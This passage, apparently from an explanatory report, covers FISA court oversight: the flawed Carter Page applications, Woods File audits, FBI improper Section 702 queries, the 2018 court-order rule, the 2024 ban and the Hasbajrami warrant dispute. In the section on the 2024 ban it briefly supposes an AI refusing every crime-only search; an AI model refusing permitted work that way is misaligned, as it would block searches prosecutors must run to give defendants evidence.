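Amici have much less to do with individual orders. The government submitted 352 applications in 2024, not counting certifications. Even if all seven appointments had been for separate applications, amici would have taken part in only 2% of them. Clarke predicted in 2014 that an occasional opponent in the most important cases would leave routine approvals much as they were. An application to read the Houston engineer's email would probably raise no new question of law. The judge would have a staff lawyer's analysis and could demand more evidence, but the evidence would come from the FBI, and nobody would be there to dispute it if it was false.

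## When the application is wrong: the Carter Page orders and the file audits

FISA court judges base their rulings on the facts the government gives them, so a genuine order can rest on false information. The best-documented example is the surveillance of Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. Judges signed four orders against Page, and the Justice Department later conceded that at least two lacked probable cause.

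### The four Carter Page orders

In the summer of 2016 the FBI was investigating whether people in the Trump campaign were coordinating with Russia's interference in the election. Investigators wanted to put Carter Page under surveillance in August, but FBI lawyers thought probable cause was a "close call", and the FBI did not apply for an order. In September it received reports about Page's alleged dealings with Russian officials from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Officials said these reports "pushed" the request "over the line", according to *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (Horowitz, 2019), the Senate testimony of the Justice Department's inspector general at the time. A department lawyer warned that someone linked to a rival campaign might have hired Steele, but the FBI's leaders still supported using the reports. The court issued its first order on 21 October 2016 and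 renewed it three times in 2017.

Horowitz found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last. The applications relied entirely on Steele for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia on the election. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main informant, whose account raised serious doubts about Steele's reports. The agents did not pass this information on to the Justice Department's lawyers, so the second and third renewals omitted it, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) notes in a correction.

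All four applications also left out that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and that Page had told the agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. One of those contacts overlapped with facts in the FBI's application. A judge who read only the application would have seen an American in touch with Russian intelligence, without learning that he had reported such contacts to the US government and that an employee of the agency thought he had been candid.

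Before the last renewal, in June 2017, an FBI agent asked whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, asked the agency and altered its emailed reply, adding that Page was "not a source", before forwarding it to the FBI agent. The final application again omitted Page's relationship with the agency. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement, though he said he had believed the added words were true. He was sentenced to probation.

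Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents or by the agents and supervisors who checked the facts, but he said none of them had given a satisfactory explanation for the errors. He declined to guess whether the court would have refused a corrected application.

The Justice Department went further, concluding that there was "insufficient predication to establish probable cause" for at least two of the four Page applications, the renewals of April and June 2017. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (January 2020) records this conclusion and the notice the court had received of material misstatements and omissions in the applications. Yet each order named Page, carried a judge's approval and had an expiry date, so an AI that checked a surveillance request against the order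 would have let the request through.

### The Woods procedures

The FBI already had a system that was supposed to prevent this. In November 2000 the court had complained about errors in 75 applications from counterterrorism cases, and in April 2001 the FBI adopted the *Woods procedures*. These require the case agent to keep a Woods File, which holds a supporting document for every factual claim in an application. If the application against the Houston engineer says the engineer flew to Vienna on 3 May, the file must contain something like the airline's record of the flight.

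The agent's supervisor reviews the file, and the agent and supervisor both sign a form confirming that the documents support every claim. Agents must recheck old claims at each renewal. They must also search FBI databases for any past relationship between the target and the FBI. When an application relies on an informant, the informant's FBI handler or another authorized person must confirm the description of the informant's reliability.

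In the Page case the agents skipped that last step. The applications gave the impression that prosecutors had considered Steele's earlier information reliable enough to use in court. Steele's handler later said he would not have approved the description if anyone had shown it to him, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). Other failures would have been harder to catch even if the agents had followed the procedures, because a Woods File supports the claims an application makes and need not reveal facts the agent left out.

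### What the auditors found in 29 files

Horowitz's office then examined whether the Page case was unusual. Its auditors visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 applications against Americans, out of 3,399 that the FBI had made in the five years to September 2019. They chose the applications by judgment, not at random, so the error rates may not hold for the rest.

The auditors published their first results in March 2020. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of the applications, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. In each of the other 25, the auditors found claims that the file contradicted or did not clearly support. They found an average of about 20 such problems per application, and about 65 in the worst one.

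FBI field lawyers and the National Security Division then went through all 29 applications, using other FBI records as well as the Woods Files. They reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the applications, and classed 205 as non-material, meaning that they could not have influenced the decision on probable cause. The final audit, in September 2021, sorts these 205 as follows:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
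|---|---|---|
| Claim differs from the source document | 93 | The target returned from a country on a different continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | A review of records took place in July 2015, not November |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" in place of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document anywhere | 17 | No record that a source's information came from the target's family |
| Wrong source named | 15 | An informant's report described as a social media search |

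The other four errors were material. One application reported that the target had expressed support for an organization, but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke the police. Another described support for a cause as support for a particular group. The government also presented old evidence about a bank account as current and omitted a required statement on an informant's reliability.

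The auditors counted another 209 claims (the same number as before, by coincidence) that lacked adequate support in the Woods File but for which the FBI later found support elsewhere. These claims may well have been true, but nobody could have confirmed them from the file, even though the agent and supervisor had signed a form saying they had.

Missing files turned out to be a wider problem. The FBI searched for the Woods Files of more than 7,000 applications made from January 2015 to March 2020, and the auditors concluded from its records that at least 183 had been missing or incomplete. That is under 3% of the total, but the FBI's updates to the court obscured the problem. In November 2020 the court heard that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods Files. The FBI counted a missing file as accounted for if a field office had rebuilt it before the deadline, and it never told the court how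 many files had needed rebuilding or repair.

### Whether the errors mattered

The government answered that very few of the errors were material and that none had undermined a finding of probable cause. Its figures seem fairly reassuring at first. The first 14 applications it reviewed contained about 2,651 factual claims. It flagged 64 of them (2.4%) and judged one to be material. Lawfare similarly described the errors in the final audit as mostly technical.

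The auditors objected to an FBI press statement in July 2020 that gave misspelled words and slightly wrong dates as examples of the non-material errors, without mentioning that most were of other kinds. In the final count, 125 of the 205 non-material errors were neither typing errors nor wrong dates. Only 2% of all the errors were material, but they affected three of the 29 applications, or about one in ten.

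The National Security Division decides which errors are material, and its lawyers also draft the applications and present them to the court. The division was still stricter than the FBI's field offices. In 30 instances, field staff told the auditors that there was no error, but the division later reported one to the court. One field office dismissed a problem as "subjective" and "not material to probable cause", but the division classed it as a material omission.

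The government's case is reasonable for errors like a wrong month, which rarely make an innocent person look like a spy. But the auditors only compared the applications with the Woods Files and did not look for relevant evidence that agents had left out. The most serious faults in the Page applications were omissions of this kind, so the audit gives little idea of how often the same thing happened to other people.

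### The court's response and the new rules

In December 2019, eight days after the inspector general's report on Page came out, the court ordered the government to explain how it would make sure that applications reflected everything material the FBI knew. In that rare public order, the court called the FBI's handling of the Page applications "antithetical" to the bureau's "heightened duty of candor", according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds 'material errors or omissions' in 2019 FISA applications*. The court also appointed an amicus, who told it in January 2020 that the FBI's planned reforms were insufficient. The government then agreed to further changes, including a change in who swears to the facts. Previously, this was usually an official at FBI headquarters, who often didn't know the case in depth. Since July 2021, it has normally been the field agent who runs the case.

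After the auditors' first results, the court required the government to name all 29 targets and assess whether any error had invalidated an order. The government reported 209 errors in response.

The FBI also changed the Woods procedures in July 2021. Agents must now identify each factual claim that needs support, for instance by numbering it. They must normally keep the file electronically, with a separate file for every application and renewal. Supervisors must compare each claim with its supporting document and attest that the department's lawyers have received any information that might reasonably cast doubt on the application. The National Security Division stopped telling field offices in advance which applications it would inspect. In May 2020 it had begun *completeness reviews*, which check a sample of applications for omitted material facts.

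Congress put some of these duties into law in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The disclosures it requires about press and political sources could have applied to Steele's reports. The applicant must also certify that the government's lawyers know of all information that might reasonably call the application into question. The act gave the Attorney General 180 days to issue procedures for reviewing case files, which can hold evidence that never reached the Woods File. Lawyers appointed by the court must give the judge a written analysis of the weaknesses in any application against an American. The court's staff were already analyzing applications this way in 2013. The act also allows up to ten years in prison for false declarations to the court, and requires at least suspension without pay or removal for officials who commit intentional misconduct before it. The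 rules for individual orders are outside Title VII, so they survived the lapse of June 2026.

The certification covers only what the person signing it knows, so an agent who has never heard of a target's work for another agency can sign it honestly.

The 2020 and 2021 audits can't show whether these reforms made applications more accurate, because all 29 applications were made before the reforms. The National Security Division told the court that between August 2020 and February 2021 it had checked 30 applications for accuracy and 42 for completeness. That shows more checking, but the number of reviews doesn't measure the number of errors. To show improvement, auditors would have to check applications made after July 2021 in the same way as the original 29 and also search them for omissions.

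### What software could check

Much of the auditors' work was comparing sentences with documents, and an AI system could do a good deal of that before an application reached the court. It could flag a numbered claim with no document attached, a date or quotation that did not match, or a document that described support for a cause where the application described support for a group. Most of the errors in the table are of this type. The auditors suggested an independent check because agents and supervisors who believe in their case may accept a claim without really confirming it, and software could supply part of that check. It would need access to the Woods File, though, because the court's order does not contain the evidence.

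A comparison of this kind would have missed the worst problems in the Page case. The interview with Steele's informant contradicted the application, but a system that read only the documents chosen to support the application would not have found it. A system with access to the whole case file might have found the interview and could then have asked a lawyer to decide whether the judge needed to know about it. Even that system would not cover everything, because some records are too restricted for the case agent to put in the Woods File and others belong to different agencies.

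Clinesmith's altered email would have been even harder for a system to detect. If the last application had stated that Page was never a source for the other agency, the email would have served as a supporting document for that claim. To detect the change, the system would have needed the agency's original message or its records on Page.

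## Improper FBI queries, 2016 to 2022

The government must show a judge its evidence before it can get an order against someone like the Houston engineer, but an FBI agent can normally search Section 702 data for the engineer's name without showing a judge anything. An improper search is therefore discovered only if someone reviews it afterwards. For several years after 2008, the National Security Division's reviews found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, and the FISA court criticised the FBI's practice every year from 2018 to 2022.

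### The ruling of October 2018

In March 2018, the government sent the court its yearly package, which included the FBI's procedures. Congress had just required agencies to record every U.S. person query term, but the FBI kept a single list of all its search terms that did not show which ones were for Americans. The FBI also did not require its staff to write down why they were searching for an American, although the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center did.

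Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FBI on both points on 18 October 2018, after hearing from three amici. He accepted the query standard as written, but found that staff had broken it so often that the procedures, as the FBI applied them, violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. He saw a "serious risk of unwarranted intrusion" into the private messages of many Americans. *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) explains that the judge was troubled less by mundane errors than by searches which suggested that staff misunderstood the standard or did not care about it, especially as FBI policy was to search the data routinely and as much as possible.

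Boasberg endorsed a remedy proposed by the amici, which would have required staff to write down their reasons for searching for an American before reading any messages the search retrieved. The government appealed rather than adopt it.

### The appeal over records

The government argued that the statute did not require a *separate* record of searches for Americans, and warned that agents would waste time researching people's nationality and still produce unreliable records. On 12 July 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review rejected these arguments in its *In re* decision. It reasoned that the FBI's list was useless for overseeing searches for Americans because nobody could pull even a representative sample of those searches from it. The court did not expect agents to investigate every name. The FBI could rely on its existing presumptions about who is a U.S. person, or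 mark a term "unknown".

The review court upheld Boasberg's ruling only on the issue of records. It left the constitutional question open because the government had to rewrite the procedures anyway. The judges said there were some reasons to doubt that the FBI was following its own rules. They noted that auditors were relying mainly on what FBI staff could remember about their searches, and thought that written reasons would help. They added that writing these need not be a burden, since staff might only have to put a "check-mark next to one of several pre-written options". The FBI later adopted a menu of this kind, which became one of the court's complaints.

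The government then conceded, according to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2019), submitting new procedures on 12 August that required both labels and written reasons. The court approved them on 4 September. A stay had suspended Boasberg's order during the appeal, and the FBI did not change its search systems until late November 2019, 13 months after the ruling.

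### Repair workers, tipsters and crime victims

Boasberg reviewed the programme again in December 2019 and wrote that there "still appear to be widespread violations". The Washington Post reported that he nevertheless approved the new certifications because he expected the new rules to help and the FBI had barely begun to apply them.

By November 2020 the court had learned of more cases. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2020) wrote that the FBI's failure to apply the standard seemed "more pervasive than was previously believed". From April to July 2019, a specialist who did background checks at one field office had searched Section 702 data for people who applied to the FBI's Citizens Academy, a course for community leaders. The specialist also searched for people who needed to enter the building to make repairs, and for people who came in to offer a tip or report that they were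 victims of a crime. A repair visit is no reason to expect that the worker's name will appear in a foreign target's messages, even though an office has reasons to check its visitors.

Elsewhere, a task-force officer ran about 69 improper searches between August and October 2019 to see whether the FBI had more information about various people. Auditors also found that the FBI had searched for evidence of ordinary crimes, such as health-care fraud, without the court order the law then required.

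The court approved the procedures again. Most of these searches came before the new systems, and the pandemic had halted on-site audits, so the judge had no evidence that the fixes had failed.

### Donors, protesters and suspects in the Capitol attack

That evidence came over the next year. DOJ OIG lists four examples of violations that the Justice Department identified and reported in 2020 and 2021: searches for people arrested in the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol attack, donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

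In the donor search, an analyst ran a *batch query*, which searches for many terms at once, on more than 19,000 donors to one campaign. The Justice Department said the candidate had lost to an incumbent. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the National Security Division concluded that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard, according to the National Review.

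In the largest search connected with the Capitol attack, an FBI employee ran batches of queries on presumed Americans, 23,132 in total, to look for foreign influence, despite having no sign that the search terms were connected to any. The court recorded that nobody accessed raw Section 702 data as a result, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). The intrusion was therefore smaller than the number of queries suggests, but the searches still broke the rule, because the standard applies when someone runs a query and not only when someone reads a message.

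Less is public about the searches for members of Congress. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who was working on changes to Section 702, said he believed the FBI had searched for him.

As the reports accumulated, Judge Rudolph Contreras issued an order on 2 September 2021. He called the problems "substantial and persistent" and the FBI's reading of the query standard "unreasonably lenient". The order required the FBI to state the full standard in its procedures, explain how it was ensuring compliance, and assess whether its current systems met legal requirements, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary. In October he postponed a decision on the next certifications, partly to get more information about the violations. He approved them on 21 April 2022, after the FBI had changed its systems and training. The opinion became public 13 months later.

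### What the total of 278,000 covers

News coverage of the April 2022 opinion reported about 278,000 improper searches. Readers can easily mistake this figure for the number of Americans whose messages the FBI read.

The total is a count of queries, and each name in a batch is a separate query, so one analyst's decision can add thousands. A person whose name and email address are both on the list can account for two queries. Many queries retrieve nothing, and when a query does return information, staff do not always open it.

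The total covers only violations that the government had found and reported to the court. The National Security Division was examining only a fraction of the FBI's queries, so the total is not an estimate of all improper searches. All the incidents in the opinion predate the corrective measures that the FBI put in place from summer 2021 through 2022, according to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023).

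The total may include searches of messages collected under individual orders as well as under Section 702. The FBI's main search system holds both kinds, and many of the reports to the court refer to "raw FISA-acquired information" without separating them.

### Why the searches went wrong

**Misunderstanding the standard.** Many staff used Section 702 data to vet people, looking them up to see whether anything bad appeared. The standard requires staff to have a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence before they search. The National Security Division noticed the trend from about 2016, and the court ruled on it in 2018. When Contreras wrote his order in September 2021, the division and the FBI still did not fully agree on what "reasonably likely" to retrieve foreign intelligence meant.

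A batch tool let staff apply a single justification to a long list of names, so one bad reason could lead to thousands of improper queries. The National Security Division had identified the problem by September 2018, when the government proposed that a lawyer approve certain batches before anyone read the results. The searches could still run without that approval. One search in August 2019 involved 16,000 people, and the government reported it to the court on 25 November, according to emptywheel's *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020). Reports of violations found in June 2019 did not reach the court until mid-September.

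FBI users could search Section 702 data by accident because, until 2021, the FBI's systems included it in every search unless the user opted out. FBI witnesses told the Justice Department's inspector general that the designers had wanted to make sure nobody missed a threat. In one system, opting out lasted only 30 minutes, after which the system displayed a notice and began including the data again. One analyst who ran 110 queries for a research paper searched all the raw FISA data without meaning to.

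The government had reported cases like this to the court by March 2020. The judge did not see how the opt-out worked until that November, when the FBI sent screenshots after a hearing. The FBI reversed the default in June and August 2021, about 15 to 17 months after the March report.

Under the systems introduced in late 2019, FBI staff who searched for an American had to give a reason before reading the messages. They could type one or choose from a menu with entries such as "subject of an investigation" or "in contact with a target" (the wording here is approximate). The entries named a category but not the facts that put the person in it, so an auditor could not tell from them whether a search was proper. An analyst could also select one without thinking about the standard. In September 2021, Judge Contreras of the FISA Court doubted that choosing from a list produced the "written statement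 of facts" that the FBI's procedures required.

**Wrong labels.** The search screen asked whether each term referred to a U.S. person, a presumed U.S. person, or "other", which covered foreigners and terms that did not refer to a person. If an agent searched for the cousin in Ohio and chose "other", the system skipped the main safeguard of 2019, which was to hide the messages and ask for a reason. The search would also be missing from the record of searches for Americans.

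The National Security Division found more than 60,000 labelling errors in searches from 2021, and over 90% of them were of this kind. Many came from large batches, and the labels had by then been in use for over a year. The rest were mostly harmless to Americans, since they gave foreigners extra protection. A mislabelled search may still have had a good reason behind it, so the 60,000 figure is not a count of baseless searches.

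### The FBI's account and its critics'

The FBI attributes the improper queries to staff mistakes. In a 2023 background briefing, a senior official said that analysts in the reported cases had misunderstood the standard and had to take further training. ODNI stressed that the incidents did not reflect the FBI's practice after the corrective measures.

Civil liberties groups have a more basic objection to the searches. The Brennan Center for Justice calls them "backdoor searches" because they reach Americans' messages without a warrant. Its list of people subjected to baseless searches also includes journalists, political commentators and a congressional chief of staff. A critic quoted by The Intercept (2019) compared many of the searches in the 2018 ruling to "fishing expeditions".

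The audits support much of the FBI's account of individual errors. DOJ OIG says the searches for the donors, the protesters and the Capitol suspects lacked a factual basis, and does not attribute them to political motives. Accidental searches and wrong labels also look more like the result of bad software than of a plan to spy on Americans. But anyone who thinks a vague suspicion justifies a search may well search for people in political news, so misunderstanding the standard can do political harm without political intent.

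Misunderstanding is harder to accept as an explanation for the whole period. By 2021 the FBI had known for years that its staff were misapplying the standard, and its own reading was still too lenient for the court. The argument that violations came before the latest fixes had also proved unreliable. The court gave it weight in 2019 and 2020, but the searches for Capitol suspects took place more than a year after the new systems arrived. ODNI had better evidence when it made the same argument in 2023, because reviews of searches from 2022 onwards found better compliance.

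Critics were also frustrated with the court. When Boasberg's December 2019 opinion became public, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center asked, "What would it take for the FISA court to say no?" The court had said no in 2018, but the stay let the FBI carry on while the government appealed. In a 2022 opinion, Contreras called the compliance problems "persistent and widespread" but approved the FBI's revised procedures. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) recounts that he also warned in the opinion that further violations might require a stronger response.

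## Court orders for searching Americans' messages: the 2018 rule and the dispute since

From early 2018 until April 2024, the law required the FBI to get a FISA court order before reading the results of certain searches for Americans, but the FBI is not known to have applied for one. This requirement is the closest precedent for an AI that must confirm a court order.

### When the FBI needed an order

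At the time, FBI staff could search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes as well as for foreign intelligence. The rule let them run such a search but could stop them from reading the messages it retrieved. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021), they needed an order when all four of these conditions held:

1. The search used a U.S. person query term.
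2. Staff had not designed it to find foreign intelligence.
3. They ran it in connection with a *predicated* criminal investigation (one the FBI had formally opened on the basis of stated facts) that did not relate to national security.
4. There was no reasonable belief that the messages could help to reduce or end a threat to life or of serious bodily harm.

Suppose the cousin in Ohio runs a clinic, and the FBI has opened an investigation into its billing. An agent who searches for the cousin solely to find evidence of fraud needs a court order before reading the cousin's messages to the arms broker. The agent doesn't need an order if he also wants intelligence about the broker, or if the FBI has only heard a rumour about the clinic and has not opened an investigation. The rule therefore gave people less protection when the FBI had less evidence against them.

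In 2019 the court found that searches for evidence of crime at earlier stages of an investigation probably raised Fourth Amendment concerns too. It kept a separate rule requiring the government to report each time staff read the results of a search about an American that was made only to find evidence of crime, whether or not the FBI had opened an investigation.

### The violations and the report of zero searches

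The court had first demanded such reports in November 2015. It had relied on the government's assurance that searches for unrelated crimes would "rarely, if ever, produce responsive results", and it wanted to check whether that was true.

By December 2019 the government had reported several violations of the order requirement, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court blamed partly on how FBI systems displayed search results. In November 2020 the court described many more. One review had found 40 searches for investigations into matters such as health-care fraud, violent gangs, bribery and racially motivated domestic terrorism. The searches were unrelated to national security and retrieved numerous items of Section 702 data. Another analyst's batch query retrieved 33 items, and the FBI could not confirm whether anyone had opened them. In a public corruption case, a staff specialist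 had read an item while vetting a possible informant.

Reviewers found violations like these at seven field offices before the pandemic halted their visits, and the court inferred that similar ones had probably occurred across the FBI. The FBI said nobody had used the retrieved information in a court case or an investigation.

In its next disclosure, the government reported that the FBI had run more than two million searches for Americans and presumed Americans from March to May 2021, and that none had sought only evidence of a crime. Staff had marked 14 searches as crime-only, but the FBI reviewed them and decided that none qualified. In September 2021, the court wrote that this reporting "strains credulity" and that under-reporting was a far more plausible explanation.

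The two million figure makes the report look slightly worse than it was. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board says one user's batch queries about possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat accounted for almost all of the FBI's U.S. person queries in the first half of 2021. The court's doubts were still reasonable, because auditors had found dozens of crime-only searches during a small number of office visits.

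The FBI had still not applied for an order by September 2023, seven months before Congress replaced the rule. The Board's staff describe the reported violations as a "handful of incidents", but one incident could include dozens of searches.

### Whether software enforced the rule

Until late November 2019, FBI systems could show staff the messages without an order. The FBI then added a control. When a user marked a search as a U.S. person query and tried to open the results, a box asked whether the search was only for evidence of a crime. The answer was already set to "No". The rest of the process depended on what the user chose:

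| User's choice | What the system did |
|---|---|
| "No", followed by a justification | Opened the messages, even if the typed justification described an ordinary crime |
| "Yes", then "Court order" | Opened the messages and, from July 2020, alerted an FBI lawyer |
| "Yes", then "Exigent circumstances" | Opened the messages and, from July 2020, alerted an FBI lawyer |
| "Yes", then "Neither" | Blocked the messages |

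The software therefore enforced the rule only against users who recognised that it applied to them and admitted they had no order. Anyone who clicked "Court order" could read the messages before the lawyer followed up. By the court's hearing in October 2020, nobody had clicked it. In the three months since the alerts began, users had answered "Yes" and still gained access 12 times, presumably by claiming an emergency. The FBI decided that all 12 answers should have been "No" because the searches were not exclusively for evidence of a crime.

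Some searches bypassed even this control. For almost a year, a fault in the bulk-search feature let users read messages without entering a justification, and about 92 people used the feature in that time. In another system, an automatic preview could show a search's results before anyone had recorded the search.

Just Security, a law and policy site, blamed the FBI's failure to seek orders on "lax system settings". The settings made violations easy, and the court worried that staff would accept the preset "No" by mistake, type in a criminal justification and read the messages anyway. A second FBI system, which was about to start storing Section 702 data in November 2020, had no preset answer. The court hoped that comparing error rates in the two systems would show how much the setting mattered, but said it was not its place to tell the government how to design computer systems.

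The FBI took such a broad view of what might count as foreign intelligence that better settings would not have been enough. From late 2016 to early 2020, one part of the FBI regularly searched FISA data for people named in homicide reports, including victims, relatives and witnesses. Most of these searches covered data collected under other parts of FISA, but similar ones in November 2019 covered Section 702 data. The FBI maintained that searching for a murder victim was reasonably likely to retrieve evidence of a crime. It also suggested that the searches "were not entirely unconnected to foreign intelligence". If such a weak connection counts, hardly any search is only for evidence of a crime, so the order requirement would almost never apply.

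The government had not clearly settled what the rule's conditions meant. In September 2021, more than three years after Congress wrote the rule, the court ordered the government to explain how staff should interpret "not designed to find and extract foreign intelligence information" and the phrase about predicated investigations, which a programmer would also have needed to know to automate the rule.

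### The ban of 2024

RISAA replaced the order requirement with a ban on FBI searches of Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime. The ban has two kinds of exception. One covers threats to life or of serious bodily harm, and the other covers litigation, including *discovery*, the process by which prosecutors give a defendant relevant evidence.

The software is also stricter. According to DOJ OIG, a user who selects evidence of a crime as the only purpose can't run the search. Even when a lawyer approves an exception, technical support staff run the search and pass on the results. This is an improvement on a system that accepted a user's claim to have an order, but the restriction still depends on the user choosing the right purpose.

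The FBI has continued to run crime-only searches. It ran 114 in 2024 and 1,081 using U.S. person terms in 2025, though the later figure may count some searches more than once. The FBI also had more discovery obligations in 2025. As of April 2026, the government had reported no improper search of this kind since the ban. An AI that refused every crime-only search could harm defendants by blocking a search for evidence that prosecutors must give them.

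Lawyers could read the ban's wording as covering all searches or only searches for Americans, and the FBI applies it to all searches. In September 2024, the FISA court asked its outside advisers whether the ban covered data collected under certifications submitted before 2024. ODNI disclosed this when it released the court's opinion.

Congress banned the only FBI searches of Section 702 data for which the statute required a court order. An agent who searches for an American to find foreign intelligence needs a lawyer's approval but no court order.

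### *United States v. Hasbajrami*

One federal judge has ruled that the Constitution requires a court order for some searches that the statute allows without one. The case involved Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident arrested in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight from New York to Turkey. Prosecutors said he was on his way to join a terrorist organization in Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government disclosed only afterwards that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. Hasbajrami withdrew his plea, failed to have the evidence excluded, and pleaded guilty again on condition that he could appeal.

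In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the collection of Hasbajrami's messages. It reasoned that the government may lawfully collect the email of a foreigner abroad without a warrant, and does not need one to continue when an American turns out to be writing to that foreigner. But the court treated searches of the stored messages differently. The government argued that it could freely search whatever it had lawfully collected, and at the hearing it would not say whether anyone had searched for Hasbajrami.

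The judges thought a search was probably a "separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable on its own. They noted that lawfully holding something does not always include the right to search it. Police who take a suspect's phone during an arrest, for example, generally need a warrant to look through it. The judges were also concerned that the scale of Section 702 collection could make the stored messages resemble the product of a dragnet. A search also lets investigators gather messages about a particular American they already have in mind, even though they are not allowed to target that person directly.

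The answer might also depend on who searches which database. The judges thought an FBI search of the bureau's own files was arguably like ordinary police work, while a search of another agency's much larger collection raised harder questions. Because the record contained too little information about the searches for Hasbajrami, the judges sent the case back to the district court.

In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, DeArcy Hall (2025) ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for a U.S. person, "at least as applied in this case". The ruling became public on 21 January 2025. The government relied on a foreign intelligence exception, which applies if the surveillance has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would probably hinder the collection of urgent information. The judge accepted the purpose but not the urgency, because the searches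 had taken place over many months. She also found that the searches would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

Hasbajrami still lost. The judge let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011, long before they could have known they needed a warrant. The published ruling blacks out most details of the searches, so outsiders can't tell how intrusive they were.

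He appealed again, and EFF (2025), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting him that argued the searches violated the warrant requirement. The Second Circuit heard the case on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization.

### The FISA court's answer

The FISA court disagrees with DeArcy Hall. In 2024 it held that searching for an American requires no warrant, because the targeting, minimization and querying procedures are consistent with the Fourth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the conflict and reports that the only other ruling on the question, in an unpublished opinion, held that such a query "is not a separate search". Lawfare also writes that DeArcy Hall's conclusion "stands alone".

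The FISA court reviews the programme as a whole and treats each query as one step in it. The court can still rule against the government under this approach, as it did in 2018, but it can also approve a programme in which many individual searches break the rules, as it did in December 2019. If each search is instead a separate Fourth Amendment event, an unreasonable search violates the rights of the person searched for, however well the programme works overall.

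The comparison with a seized phone only partly supports Hasbajrami. The police officer had no right to read anything on the phone, but an analyst who works on the arms broker may already read the broker's mail, including the cousin's letters. The FISA court's approach makes sense for that analyst. It is less convincing when an agent searches for the cousin's name and retrieves messages from several foreign targets' accounts at once. Reading one target's mail would not have produced that collection, which the agent assembled out of interest in the cousin.

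If the Second Circuit upheld DeArcy Hall's ruling, the FISA court's rules would still allow the FBI to search without a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service. But trial judges in that circuit could exclude the resulting evidence. An agent might not know when searching whether a prosecution would follow, or where.

### The bills and the objections to a warrant

Congress could settle much of this by writing its own requirement, since it can protect people more than the Constitution demands. In April 2024, the House voted 212 to 212 on a proposal to add a warrant requirement to RISAA. Because a tie defeats a proposal, it "failed by a single vote", in the words of *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article.

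Three bills from early 2026 (S. 3893, S. 4082 and H.R. 7901) would require the government to have a warrant to access information about Americans obtained under Section 702. In June, shortly before the law lapsed, *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) presented EFF's position as "Warrant Requirement or Bust".

Opponents say a warrant would take too long. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told senators at his confirmation hearing that requiring one to search the data "in real time" was incompatible with protecting Americans. Supporters can answer that an emergency exception would cover urgent threats, as it did in the 2018 rule, and that a lawyer already has to approve most searches for Americans in advance. The searches for Hasbajrami also went on for so long that DeArcy Hall called it "simply inconceivable" that seeking a warrant would have defeated their purpose. But that is one case, and there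 is no evidence from the 2018 rule of how long an order would take, because the FBI never asked for one.

A second objection is the volume of queries. No court could have reviewed the millions that the FBI ran in early 2021. By 2025 the number of U.S. person queries had fallen to 7,413, still about 29 times the number of individual surveillance applications the FISA court handled that year. The number of warrants could be much smaller than the number of queries, because under a rule like that of 2018 a search that retrieves nothing needs no order, and a judge could consider related names together. Even so, the court would probably need more judges and staff.

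The hardest objection to answer is that officials often lack probable cause when they search. ODNI says that agencies often run U.S. person queries as the first step in detecting a possible threat, when they "may not have probable cause". In the case of the Texas hospital company, the FBI has a good reason to look for its name in the hackers' messages but no reason to think the company is a foreign agent. A law could allow the search with the company's consent, or require probable cause that the messages contain evidence of the break-in, which the FBI might well have. Neither solution helps much when investigators are trying to find out which of thousands of companies the hackers have attacked.

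Supporters want a warrant rule largely because it would stop searches made without probable cause. The Second Circuit objected to investigators looking through an American's messages with no reason to suspect a crime, or even to expect that the database contains anything about that person. The present query standard already forbids searches with no factual basis, so the dispute is about searches that rest on specific facts but fall short of probable cause. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff say that U.S. person queries have helped to avert several threats to life and infrastructure since 2023. Their public report does not give the number of those queries that a warrant rule would have prevented, which is the figure Congress would need.

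According to Just Security, DeArcy Hall's ruling requires the government either to get a warrant or to show that an exception applies. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service fear that officials could routinely claim that a warrant would delay urgent work. A statute could have the same weakness if it let staff decide for themselves when an exception applied, as the FBI's software did with emergencies.

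### What an AI could confirm

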